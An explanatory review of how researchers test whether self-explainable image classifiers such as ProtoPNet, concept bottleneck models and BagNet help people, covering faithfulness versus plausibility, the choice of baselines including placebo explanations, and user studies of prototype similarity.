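# Testing whether self-explainable classifiers help people

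## What self-explainable classifiers are and how their explanations might help people

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might assign a photograph to a bird species or a knee X-ray to a grade of arthritis. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute a category from pixels through millions of small numerical steps that nobody can follow by eye. A self-explainable classifier, which researchers also call interpretable by design, is one whose explanation is part of the computation that produces its prediction. Its designers arrange the computation so that people can understand some intermediate stage, which users see along with the prediction.

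The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes for a model that was not built to explain itself. GradCAM, a common post-hoc method, produces a heatmap of the image regions that contributed to a trained network's prediction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, objected that such heatmaps do not show how a network reaches its decision. A post-hoc method can also be inaccurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained an ordinary network on bird photographs and then tried to recover attributes such as wing colour from its internal values. They got 9.3% of the attributes wrong on average, against about 3% for networks trained to predict the attributes.

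### Three designs

CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a standard benchmark for self-explainable classifiers, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, including the red-bellied woodpecker.

ProtoPNet, the network that Chen and colleagues introduced, compares parts of the photograph with prototypes. A prototype is a learned example, here the internal representation of a patch from some training photograph. The network first converts the image into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one per region. For each prototype p_j it measures the distance to every grid vector z, converts the distance into a similarity and keeps the highest value:

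s_j = max over z of log[ (‖z − p_j‖² + 1) / (‖z − p_j‖² + ε) ]

Here ε is a small positive constant. The similarity stays near zero when no region lies close to the prototype, and it climbs as the distance shrinks. The score of species k is then a weighted sum:

score_k = Σ_j w_kj · s_j

In the woodpecker photograph, the bird's head matched a red-bellied woodpecker's head prototype with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing matched a wing prototype with a similarity of 4.392. If both weights are 1, their value at the start of training, these two matches add 10.891 to the correct species' score. The model has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, so it makes 2,000 comparisons in total. The user sees pairs of patches, each suggesting that a part of the bird looks like a part of a known one.

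A concept bottleneck model (CBM) works in two steps. A function g predicts named concepts from the image x, and a function f predicts the label from those concepts alone:

y = f(g(x))

Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes for birds, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single linear layer for f. The only input f receives about the woodpecker is therefore 112 numbers. The user can change these numbers, which is called an intervention. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird that is mislabelled because g fails to detect its striped chest. The user switches "striped chest" on, the model recomputes f with the new value, and the label is now right.

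Developers can train g and f separately or together. Joint training uses errors in the predicted label to adjust the concept scores, which improves accuracy. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, the separately trained model 24.0%, and an ordinary network 17.5%.

BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, designed, adds up evidence from small regions. The network processes each square patch of the image in isolation (9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version) and gives it an evidence value for every class. The class score is the average over all N patches:

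score_k = (1/N) · Σ_i e_k(patch_i)

A patch of the woodpecker's red crown might carry much evidence for the species and a patch of blurred leaves hardly any. A heatmap of these values shows exactly what makes up the sum, because no patch's contribution depends on the content of distant parts of the image. This also makes BagNet somewhat insensitive to how the parts are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five loose wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. With 33-pixel patches, BagNet still ranked the correct category in its top five for 87.6% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

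### Faithful and plausible explanations

All three designs put the explanation inside the computation, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that this makes the explanation true. They distinguish two properties that researchers often conflate. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing.

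When Brendel and Bethge looked up which image patches gave BagNet the most evidence for "tench", a large fish, they found human fingers against a greenish background. Fingers predict the label well because anglers like to hold a tench up for the camera. BagNet's heatmap describes the model correctly, but few people would accept fingers as a reason to call something a fish.

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite case. The researchers trained ProtoPNets on the CUB birds after applying heavy JPEG compression to the images of 100 randomly chosen species. Given a compressed test photograph of one of those species, the networks matched its parts to prototypes in ways that looked sensible. The similarity scores dropped sharply when the researchers used the uncompressed version, which looks almost the same to a person. The scores had depended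 partly on compression artefacts, and the displayed matches did not show this. ProtoPNet's class score is still an exact weighted sum of similarities, but a user who sees two wings side by side wrongly concludes that their visible likeness produced the score.

Named concepts can have the same problem. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined the concept labels that most CBMs learn from. By convention, every photograph of a species gets the same labels, so a bird from a species with a curved beak is labelled as having one even when it faces away from the camera. These labels agree with annotations of the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Classifiers given the individual annotations as input identified the species 37.5% of the time, while published CBMs exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, with one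 annotator per image, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling. The gap is still large enough to raise the question of what else the concept scores contain. Saralajew and colleagues also built a model that computes each concept score from one small patch of the image, and many of its scores for body, wing and tail concepts relied on the bird's head.

Jacovi and Goldberg thus treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to verify. They add that asking people is the wrong way to verify it, because a person who could tell whether the explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Researchers use indirect checks instead, such as deleting the parts that an explanation marks as important and observing whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis,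 notes that such checks rest on different assumptions and can give different results, so how to measure faithfulness remains an open problem. Solving it would not be enough, because a faithful breakdown into concepts does not guarantee that anyone can interpret the concepts, as *FaCT* (2025) acknowledges of its own classifier.

### Five things a test can ask

People want various things from an explanation. Kim, Meister and colleagues, in *HIVE*, a 2022 framework for human studies of visual explanations, mention catching the model's errors, reaching a more accurate answer, understanding how the model works and deciding how far to trust it. CBMs add the hope of putting the model right. A study can turn these hopes into five questions:

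- Do people read the parts as the model does? Shown the woodpecker's wing and the matching prototype, do they find the two alike?
- Can people predict the model's output? In forward simulation they receive an input and its explanation and name the output. In counterfactual simulation they work out how the output changes when the input changes.
- Can people spot the model's errors?
- Do people decide better with the model's help? The usual measure is team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct.
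- Can people correct the model, by changing a concept value so that the label improves?

Success on one of these questions does not guarantee success on the next. Somebody may agree with every wing and head match ProtoPNet shows and still be unable to predict its output, because the output depends on the weights and on how strongly 2,000 prototypes respond. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of prototype models, adds that a match between two patches does not show whether colour, shape or texture produced it. A user who assumes it was colour when it was texture may mispredict the model's output on the next bird.

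Predicting a model's output is a different skill from spotting its errors. In forward simulation, participants predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. A participant who has learned the model's behaviour perfectly will also predict its mistakes, but needs some knowledge of birds to recognise them as mistakes.

If a participant doubts the label and there are only two possible species, rejecting one means choosing the other, but with 200 species, 199 remain, and the final decision may be no better than before. It also matters whether people pay attention to the explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found that results from a test of predicting an AI's output did not carry over to real decisions. They had expected this, reasoning that a prediction test forces people to study the explanation,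 whereas people making a decision can ignore it.

Better decisions also don't show that people can correct the model, since the label alone may have produced all the benefit. Correction also requires f to use a concept value in the way the user understands it. Saralajew and colleagues describe how this can fail. If the "curved beak" score actually tracks cues to the species as a whole, training fits f to treat it as evidence about the species. When a user inspects the beak and changes the score, f then treats a correction about the beak as evidence about the species. The audit by Saralajew and colleagues tests whether concept values meet this requirement, but it doesn't test the interventions themselves, so it doesn't show how often the failure occurs in use.

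An explanation can even succeed at a later question without succeeding at an earlier one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a rigged heatmap, which highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those predictions and do better at their task without learning anything true about how the classifier works.

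### Three levels of evaluation

The five questions don't specify who takes the test or how closely it resembles real use. For that, researchers still use a scheme from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017).

Application-grounded evaluation has real users do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, or a shortened version of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the explanations compared with those that human experts would give a colleague. This evaluation provides the most direct evidence and is the most expensive. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. It includes forward and counterfactual simulation, as well as asking participants which of two explanations is better. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the model on a formal stand-in for interpretability,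 such as the number of features or prototypes the model uses.

The boundaries between these levels are somewhat unclear. Buçinca and colleagues classify their decision task as application-grounded even though their participants were ordinary internet users, because the system was meant for such users. *XALIGN* (2026) describes its own study as closest to application-grounded for a more traditional reason: domain experts interpreted explanations on a real dataset.

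Doshi-Velez and Kim say that testing without people suits model classes that human experiments have already validated, though they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. The validation condition looks hard to meet at present. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) reported a human study. Their keyword search presumably also caught surveys and theoretical work, so the share among papers that propose a method should be higher, but it would have to be many times higher for human validation to be common.

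### Does interpretability need human tests at all?

Kim and colleagues hold that interpretability is fundamentally human-centred and that researchers must evaluate it that way. Several recent works take a similar view. *XALIGN* treats faithfulness and stability as necessary but insufficient for an explanation that people can act on. The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes judging explanations by the actions they make possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner mechanisms of neural networks, lists human interpretability as a dimension separate from faithfulness and suggests testing it by having people predict a model's behaviour with and without an explanation.

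In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) aim to answer much of the question without user studies. They start with an idealised user who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time and computing capacity. They then set out three premises for a model this user can interpret: each concept means the same in the model as it does to the user, the output depends only on the concepts, and the model combines the concepts only in ways the user can work through.

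Each premise becomes a mathematical condition. For example, the premise that the output depends on the concepts requires the label to stay the same if the background changes but the woodpecker's concept scores don't. Checking this doesn't require participants. A CBM satisfies the condition by construction, because f receives only the concept scores, and Barbiero and colleagues rate ProtoPNet as satisfying it too. They argue that once the premises are chosen, how well a model satisfies them is an objective fact that analysis or measurement can establish. User studies are still the right way to choose the premises, to decide how to display the model's behaviour, and to test any claim that a person can predict the model or intervene on it successfully with new inputs.

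That last concession covers most of the five questions, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to. The formal approach has an advantage where it applies, since a proof about an architecture holds for every input, while a user study samples a few dozen. It is weakest on the premise about meaning, because agreement between model and user is defined by the user's own judgements, which somebody has to collect. In practice, researchers use a dataset's annotations instead, and the audit by Saralajew and colleagues shows that these can be a poor substitute. For example, a CBM whose "curved beak" score tracks the whole species fully satisfies the condition on dependence, even though the score doesn't mean what a user would take it to mean.

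The premise about limited capacity also raises an empirical question, which is how many concepts a person can inspect. Barbiero and colleagues analysed Steerling-8B, a language model built around some 33,000 labelled concepts, and found that its predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of them. They considered 500 still too many for a person to inspect and tried a version restricted to 16, which performed worse. Koh and colleagues gave their bird classifier 112 concepts. Bogani and colleagues used only six in a CBM that they tested with participants.

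## Choosing what to compare the explanation with

Each of the five questions produces a score, but the score means little by itself. If people who see a classifier's explanations get 82% of their decisions right, the explanations may have helped, but the task may also be easy, or people might have done just as well with only the classifier's label. Researchers therefore need a baseline, which is a condition or method to compare the explanation with. The choice of baseline determines what they can conclude from a difference in scores.

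| Baseline | What people get | What a better score with the explanation shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing (the score is a calculation) | People did better than guessing |
| No AI | The input | The label and explanation together helped |
| Label only | The input and the prediction | The explanation helped, through its content or its mere presence |
| Label with confidence score | The prediction and how certain the model is | The explanation did more than signal certainty |
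| Placebo | The prediction and an explanation with no new information | The content of the explanation helped |
| Raw examples | Many inputs with the model's prediction for each | The explanation taught people more than watching the model would |
| Post-hoc explanation of an equally accurate black box | A prediction and, for instance, a heatmap | Building the explanation into the model paid off for users |
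| Rival self-explainable classifier | Its prediction and its own kind of explanation | One design serves people better than the other |

Chance is the easiest of these baselines to beat. Kim and colleagues use it when they test whether people can tell correct predictions from wrong ones. However, 50% is the right figure for chance only when half the predictions are wrong. If the classifier is right on 70% of the test items, someone who calls every prediction correct will score 70% without looking at anything.

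### A worked example

The numbers in this example are imaginary. Four randomly formed groups sort the same bird photographs into two species. People with no AI get 70% right. People who see the classifier's label get 78%, people who see the label with a placebo explanation get 79%, and people who see the label with the real explanation get 82%. The total gain splits into three parts:

82 − 70 = (78 − 70) + (79 − 78) + (82 − 79) = 8 + 1 + 3

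Of the 12-point gain, 8 points come from the label, 1 from the presence of some explanation, and 3 from what the explanation says. A study with only the first and last groups might credit all 12 points to the explanation. Adding a label-only group would reduce that figure to 4, and adding a placebo group as well would reduce it to 3. CBMs need another condition, because seeing the concept values and being able to change them help people in separate ways.

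The classifier's own accuracy belongs next to these numbers. If it is 85%, anyone who accepted every label would have beaten all four groups, and an explanation could raise accuracy just by persuading people to accept more labels. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises this doubt about a group of studies in which people did better with explanations than with AI recommendations alone. People with explanations did not outperform the AI working by itself in any of these studies, so it is unclear whether the explanations improved anyone's judgement. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) includes this comparison, measuring the team against both the person alone and the AI alone.

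### Separating the explanation from the label

Studies do not always separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), the "no explanation" group received no prediction either. Any advantage the other groups had over it could come entirely from being told that a claim is false.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) used a cleaner design. Its 300 online participants read descriptions of real people and judged either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone had a high income. A third of the participants had no AI, a third saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a post-hoc explanation, a short rule sufficient to produce that prediction. On the income task, both AI groups did better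 than the group without AI, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On the reoffending task, no groups differed significantly. With 50 people per group on each task, the study could easily have missed a 3-point difference like the one in the imaginary example, so it does not show that the rules were useless. It does show that beating chance can be weak evidence that an explanation helps, because 90% of all participants did so, including many who had no AI.

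Results vary when the control group sees only the model's prediction. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared three kinds of explanation with such a control. Earlier work had supported counterfactual explanations that give a single changed value, but in this study only those that give a range of values improved people's understanding of the model significantly over the control. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found a large benefit. In a manufacturing task, domain experts who saw heatmaps had a median error rate one fifth of that of experts who saw only the predictions of a black box, a model whose workings they could not inspect. Because the control group also saw predictions, the predictions alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

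A plain label may still be too weak a control, because an explanation often reveals how certain the model is. A ProtoPNet user who sees two very high similarity scores can take them as a sign of certainty without considering what the patches have in common. If that is all the user learns from the display, a single percentage would be a simpler way to provide it. The fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* controls for this by showing everyone the AI's verdict and its certainty. One group sees nothing more, another also gets an explanation of the verdict, and a third gets an explanation of the uncertainty. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation's behavioural value as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. In one of the studies it reanalyses, the control group saw the model's confidence,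 so people without the explanation already had a good deal of information.

### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation reads like an explanation but gives the person no new information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested one with chess puzzles. Online participants practised on up to ten puzzles involving forks and pins, two basic attacking tactics. After a wrong move, an AI agent recommended the right one. One group got only the recommendation. The placebo group also read messages such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they could have inferred from the recommendation. The third group got what the researchers call actionable explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved up to five more puzzles without help.

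The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so fewer mistakes and faster solutions both raised it. On the test, the average was 0.129 with actionable explanations, 0.110 with none and 0.102 with placebos. Every puzzle needs two moves, so these scores correspond to perfect solutions in about 30, 41 and 48 seconds. Actionable explanations were significantly better than placebos but not significantly better than no explanation. Satisfaction did not differ between the groups. During practice, the placebo group did best, and significantly better than the group without explanations. A study that measured only performance with the agent present would therefore have made the placebos look useful.

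Shymanski and colleagues point out a flaw in their comparison with no explanation. Each explanation temporarily blurred the rest of the screen, which slowed and perhaps annoyed the people who received it. The placebo group had the same interruptions as the actionable group, so the comparison between those two is more trustworthy. A placebo is therefore worth including even when nobody expects it to have an effect of its own.

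In a follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits. A typical placebo explanation stated that filing at 70 produces the most benefits for this individual. The actionable version added the reason, a long expected lifespan. Test answers were off by an average of 2.52 years with actionable explanations, 3.05 with placebos and 2.87 with no explanation. The placebo and no-explanation groups were statistically equivalent, to within half a year. Yet participants were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were actionable or placebos.

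In both experiments the researchers wrote the explanations by hand to teach a skill, so the results don't carry over directly to the patches and concept scores of an image classifier, but the placebo method does. For a CBM, a placebo might list the concepts the model uses (wing colour, beak shape, chest pattern) without giving their values for this bird. Shymanski and colleagues built their placebos from restated facts and mention tautologies and off-topic remarks as alternatives. They rule out random, misleading or false explanations as baselines. Prototypes from the wrong bird, for example, could mislead people, and a real explanation would then look good just because it did no harm.

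*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect, with language models in place of human readers. Written explanations of an energy forecast made the models more confident in their answers but no more accurate. A placebo control showed that the extra confidence came from the presence of text. The study does not establish whether people would respond the same way.

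### Raw examples without an explanation

People can learn how a classifier behaves just by seeing its predictions. If they look at enough photographs labelled with those predictions, they may notice that birds with a red crown always get the same label. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether two kinds of explanation help people more than seeing the predictions alone.

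The researchers needed to know what the model really based its predictions on, so they generated images of two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Peeky's legs point inwards along the body and Stretchy's point outwards. When the legs were in between, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Unambiguous Stretchies tended to have rounder blocks. Background colour and posture had no connection with the class.

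The researchers trained a neural network on these images to 96.7% accuracy, then changed one attribute at a time to find out what it had learned. Changing the legs flipped the prediction for 41.7% of images, changing the animal's colour for 7.1%, and changing the block shape for 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, but in no consistent direction. The network therefore relied on legs, colour and shape. Participants had to mark each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network's predictions, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

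Each of 240 participants saw one of three displays, all of the same network and all with the same number of images:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 images in five columns, from those the network was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies. It contained no explanation.
- Counterfactual explanations showed how an image would have to change for the output to change. The network turns an image x into a vector of features z = φ(x) and computes its score as wᵀz + b. Because φ is invertible, the researchers could move the features along w and turn the result back into an image, x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw). The score then changes by exactly αwᵀw.
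- Concept-based explanations came from an algorithm that split the network's internal activity into recurring patterns. The display showed example images for five of these patterns and highlighted the corresponding regions. The patterns had no names, unlike the concepts in a CBM.

After excluding people whose written answers showed serious misunderstandings, Sixt and colleagues analysed 192 participants. The table gives the percentage who answered correctly.

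| Display | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline grid | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

People shown the grid scored almost 50 points higher than people shown the concepts. The concept group did worse than guessing on every attribute, and about four in five of them thought the irrelevant background mattered. Their comments suggest this was because the highlighting often covered the whole animal, so they couldn't tell whether it referred to colour, shape or pose. Prototype patches have the same ambiguity.

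Counterfactuals did about as well as the grid overall, and the difference of 3.7 points was not significant. They helped with the legs and with the colour bias, which many people missed in the grid. They did worse on the background, because the altered images changed it very slightly and some participants took this to mean that the background mattered. The overall score alone would have hidden both effects. But the researchers did not plan the tests of individual attributes in advance, so these are weaker evidence than the overall comparison.

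Exclusions removed 21 of 80 people from the concept group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 9 from the baseline group. A display may itself cause confusion, so removing confused people probably made both explanations look better than they were.

Sixt and colleagues did not test ProtoPNet or BagNet. They had designed the images to be hard for methods that analyse patches separately, since no single patch shows where the legs are relative to the body. Their lasting contribution is the baseline, which takes little effort to produce and was hard to beat. The task was not trivial, since only 49% of participants in a preliminary study found the colour bias with the grid. *Pando* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. It measures how much a tool that reads a model's internal workings adds to what an evaluator can learn from a set of queries and the model's answers.

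### Michie's ultra-strong criterion

The grid of examples is a baseline for learning about the model. A similar baseline for learning about the task itself is studying the data alone. In 1988 Donald Michie, an AI researcher, distinguished three grades of machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions with data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, and they must then outperform people who studied the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that this requirement makes the value of an explanation a question to settle by experiment.

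Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the criterion as a difference between two groups drawn at random from the same population H:

E_ex(D, H, M(E)) = τ_ex(D, H₂, M(E)) − τ_h(D, H₁, E)

Here D is the task, for example telling two bird species apart, and E is a set of examples with the right answers. Group H₁ studies E. Group H₂ studies M(E), the explanation that machine M produces after learning from E. Both groups then work on new cases without their material, and τ is each group's average performance. If the birdwatchers who studied the explanation got 75% right and those who studied the examples got 70%, E_ex would be 5 points. The machine can count as ultra-strong only if E_ex is above zero and a suitable statistical test supports the difference.

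Explanations can also make people perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses with explanations of a strategy that a program had learned. The explanations helped when the rules were short and easy to carry out. When the rules were too complex, people given explanations did significantly worse than people who had practised without them. A comparison with people who had received no training could have missed this harm, because people given a poor explanation may still do better than people taught nothing.

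Writing good explanations by hand takes an expert's time in every new field, so in 2025 Ai and colleagues tried to automate it. Their program learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to ruling out half of the possible faults. Language models turned the program's rules into plain English, and the researchers checked the text for errors. They then compared three groups totalling 144 people. One practised alone with feedback, one also read the language models' explanations, and one read short explanations written by experts. The test covered circuits and two related problems, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list.

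The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the problems, so the machine-written explanations failed the criterion. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had started well, the experts' explanations produced a clear advantage on circuits over both other groups, but the machine-written explanations did not. Language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above handwritten templates that had succeeded with people in earlier experiments. Ai and colleagues suspect that the machine-written explanations were too long for the difficulty of the task. They were written by DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best models available, so newer models might do better. Their explanations would still need testing with people, since the language-model judges preferred explanations that failed the criterion.

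### Making a comparison between methods fair

The baselines so far keep the model the same and vary what people see of it. Researchers can't do this when they test whether a self-explainable classifier serves people better than a black box with a post-hoc explanation, or better than a rival design, because the explanation is part of the model and changing one changes the other. Kim and colleagues faced this problem when they used one framework, with nearly 1,000 participants, to evaluate four methods: GradCAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

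The models should be equally accurate, because a difference in accuracy alone can determine the result. Alufaisan and colleagues drew a different random sample of 50 cases for each participant, so the AI was more accurate for some participants than for others. The AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of how well participants did. The joint CBM of Koh and colleagues had an error rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and a difference of that size could cancel most of the 3-point benefit in the imaginary example.

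Equal average accuracy does not make a comparison fair if participants see different items or the two models fail on different ones, because an obvious error on a sparrow is easier to catch than a subtle one on a gull. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) avoided this problem by showing participants three classifiers that made the same decisions on the same five images and asking them to pick the one most accurate on other data. Participants had only the explanations to guide their choice. However, the researchers had selected images on which the more accurate classifiers gave the more reasonable explanations, so the test measures whether people can use an informative explanation, not how often explanations are informative.

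The comparison condition should also contain a similar amount of information. Sixt and colleagues held the number of images constant, but this equalises information only roughly, because a row of counterfactuals shows several versions of one animal, whereas a row of the grid shows different animals. Lukassen and colleagues controlled the content more tightly. Their written explanations described certain numbers about the forecast and the model's past performance, so they tested the text only against a condition that already included those numbers. Otherwise, any benefit from the numbers would have looked like a benefit of the text. The language models serving as judges estimated the size of the forecast's error correctly 41.7% of the time with the numbers and 39.2% with the text added.

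Finally, each method needs an interface that suits it, which can conflict with keeping everything else the same. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises Kim and colleagues for a display that grouped the prototypes by class and hid how strongly each one responded to the image. Many prototype models combine those responses to reach a label, so participants were judging the model's reasoning with part of it missing. Showing the strength of each response also reveals how confident the model is, so a study that does this should give the comparison group a confidence score.

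## Testing whether people see what the model sees in a prototype or concept

A ProtoPNet explanation informs users only if the similarity they see is the one the model computed. Users who misread a match will carry the mistake into every later use of the explanation, so it makes sense to test for misreadings first. The test is also fairly easy to run, because participants need only everyday knowledge of birds and don't have to tell 200 species apart.

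Elhadri and colleagues distinguish two problems. People may not recognise what a prototype shows, or may find it irrelevant to the task, as when it shows a patch of sky. Or they may recognise the prototype but see no resemblance to the region the model matched with it.

### Choosing between prototypes

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili tested both in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* in 2023. They trained six prototype classifiers: ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and four other variations on ProtoPNet's idea. TesNet pushes the prototypes of a class to capture different things, ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, SPARROW is designed to learn narrow and distinct prototypes, and Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position. As a baseline, they added ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups those that a trained network represents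 in similar ways, but isn't itself a classifier.

The images showed birds from CUB, cars from a collection of 196 models, and seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves from ImageNet. All the classifiers used the same underlying network. The researchers trained each to at least 70% accuracy on birds and cars and 90% on the seven animal groups, except for ProtoPool, which reached only 49.53% on cars.

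ProtoPNet normally marks a prototype with a rectangle. Davoodi and colleagues found cases where the model had responded to the background but the rectangle also included part of the bird, which made the prototype look more sensible than it was. They outlined the area of strong response instead.

In the first experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw two prototypes from different methods and picked the better one. A good prototype was supposed to contain identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. The workers had to imagine someone pointing at the marked region and saying that this part made the subject a bird, and decide whether they would agree. To take part, they had to answer all seven questions of a qualification test correctly. Two of every ten pairs were checks with a known answer.

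The second experiment used the same layout to test matches. Each option consisted of a prototype and the region it had matched in a new image, and workers picked the option whose two regions were conceptually closer. The researchers used only the prototypes that contributed most to the classification. ACE does no matching, so for it they showed two segments from the same group.

They then ran both experiments again with new pairs and two more answers, "Both" and "None". The table shows how often, as a percentage, workers preferred each method when they had to choose one, and how often they accepted it, alone or as part of "Both", when they didn't have to.

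| Method | Prototype preferred | Prototype accepted | Match preferred | Match accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73.3 | 95.2 | 71.9 | 43.0 |
| ProtoTree | 63.6 | 89.6 | 51.9 | 35.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 51.7 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 40.4 |
| ProtoPool | 47.4 | 61.1 | 48.3 | 31.7 |
| SPARROW | 38.7 | 51.8 | 43.9 | 36.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38.0 | 60.3 | 46.1 | 35.0 |
| ACE | 37.6 | 53.3 | 22.6 | 30.6 |

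The "preferred" columns can't show that any method is good. Each forced choice has one winner, so the seven figures average about 50% and one method comes top even if all the images are bad. TesNet won 73% of the choices between prototypes and 72% of the choices between matches, but when workers could also answer "Both" or "None", they accepted 95.18% of its prototypes and only 42.98% of its matches. For ProtoPNet, the acceptance rates were 65.50% and 40.41%.

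Nine in ten of ProtoTree's prototypes were acceptable, but only about one in three of its matches were, which is an even larger proportional drop than TesNet's. A gallery of clear prototypes in a paper is therefore weak evidence that users will follow the comparisons.

Davoodi and colleagues kept the pairs, instead of showing one image at a time and asking whether it was acceptable, so that they could see whether the ranking stayed similar when the format changed. A drastic change in the ranking would have suggested a fault in the method. The top two stayed the same in both experiments, though SPARROW moved from sixth to third on matches.

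Workers still saw the prototypes in pairs and were asked to choose the better one, so an adequate prototype could lose to an excellent one and count as rejected. They accepted ProtoTree's prototypes 74% of the time beside ProtoPNet's and 97% of the time beside ACE's. Some of this difference is chance, with only about 60 pairs per combination, but the acceptance rates probably depend somewhat on which method's prototype was shown alongside. Workers also never judged bird patches matched at random, so we don't know how far an acceptance rate of 40% would be above the rate for random matches.

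A classifier can be accurate even when its matches look wrong. Davoodi and colleagues trained a TesNet on the seven animal groups with one prototype per group. It classified about 88% of the images correctly, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. Suppose a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.3 to the fox prototype and 0.1 to each of the other six. The classifier will label it correctly because 0.3 is the highest value, but it will show the user a poor match as the reason. More prototypes may allow closer matches, but they also give the user more to examine.

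### Rating the similarity

Kim and colleagues had studied the same question a year earlier using ratings. In HIVE's studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, each with 50 participants, people judged the models' predictions and rated how similar each prototype was to its matched region. The researchers correlated these ratings with the models' own similarity scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

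The correlation for ProtoTree was 0.06. In one example from HIVE that Elhadri and colleagues reproduce, ProtoTree gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs that people may well find dissimilar. ProtoPNet's scores aren't comparable across images, so Kim and colleagues correlated ranks instead. Neither correlation was significant, at −0.25 in one study (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in another (p = 0.12).

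The ProtoPNet result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Coefficients and p-values of that size correspond to only about ten data points, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.63 to be significant. Kim and colleagues found no sign that people and ProtoPNet agree, but a study this small could have missed moderate agreement.

Davoodi and colleagues object to HIVE's ratings because people use a fine-grained scale inconsistently when its points aren't defined, so one person's 2 may be another's 4. They also criticise HIVE for covering only two prototype methods on one dataset, for using the default rectangles, and for measuring prototypes against species labels that participants lacked the expertise to judge. The objection about scales matters most here, because inconsistent ratings add noise that pulls a correlation towards zero. The true correlation for ProtoTree may therefore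 be higher than 0.06, but it's unlikely to be high, given that workers who only had to choose rather than rate accepted 35% of its matches.

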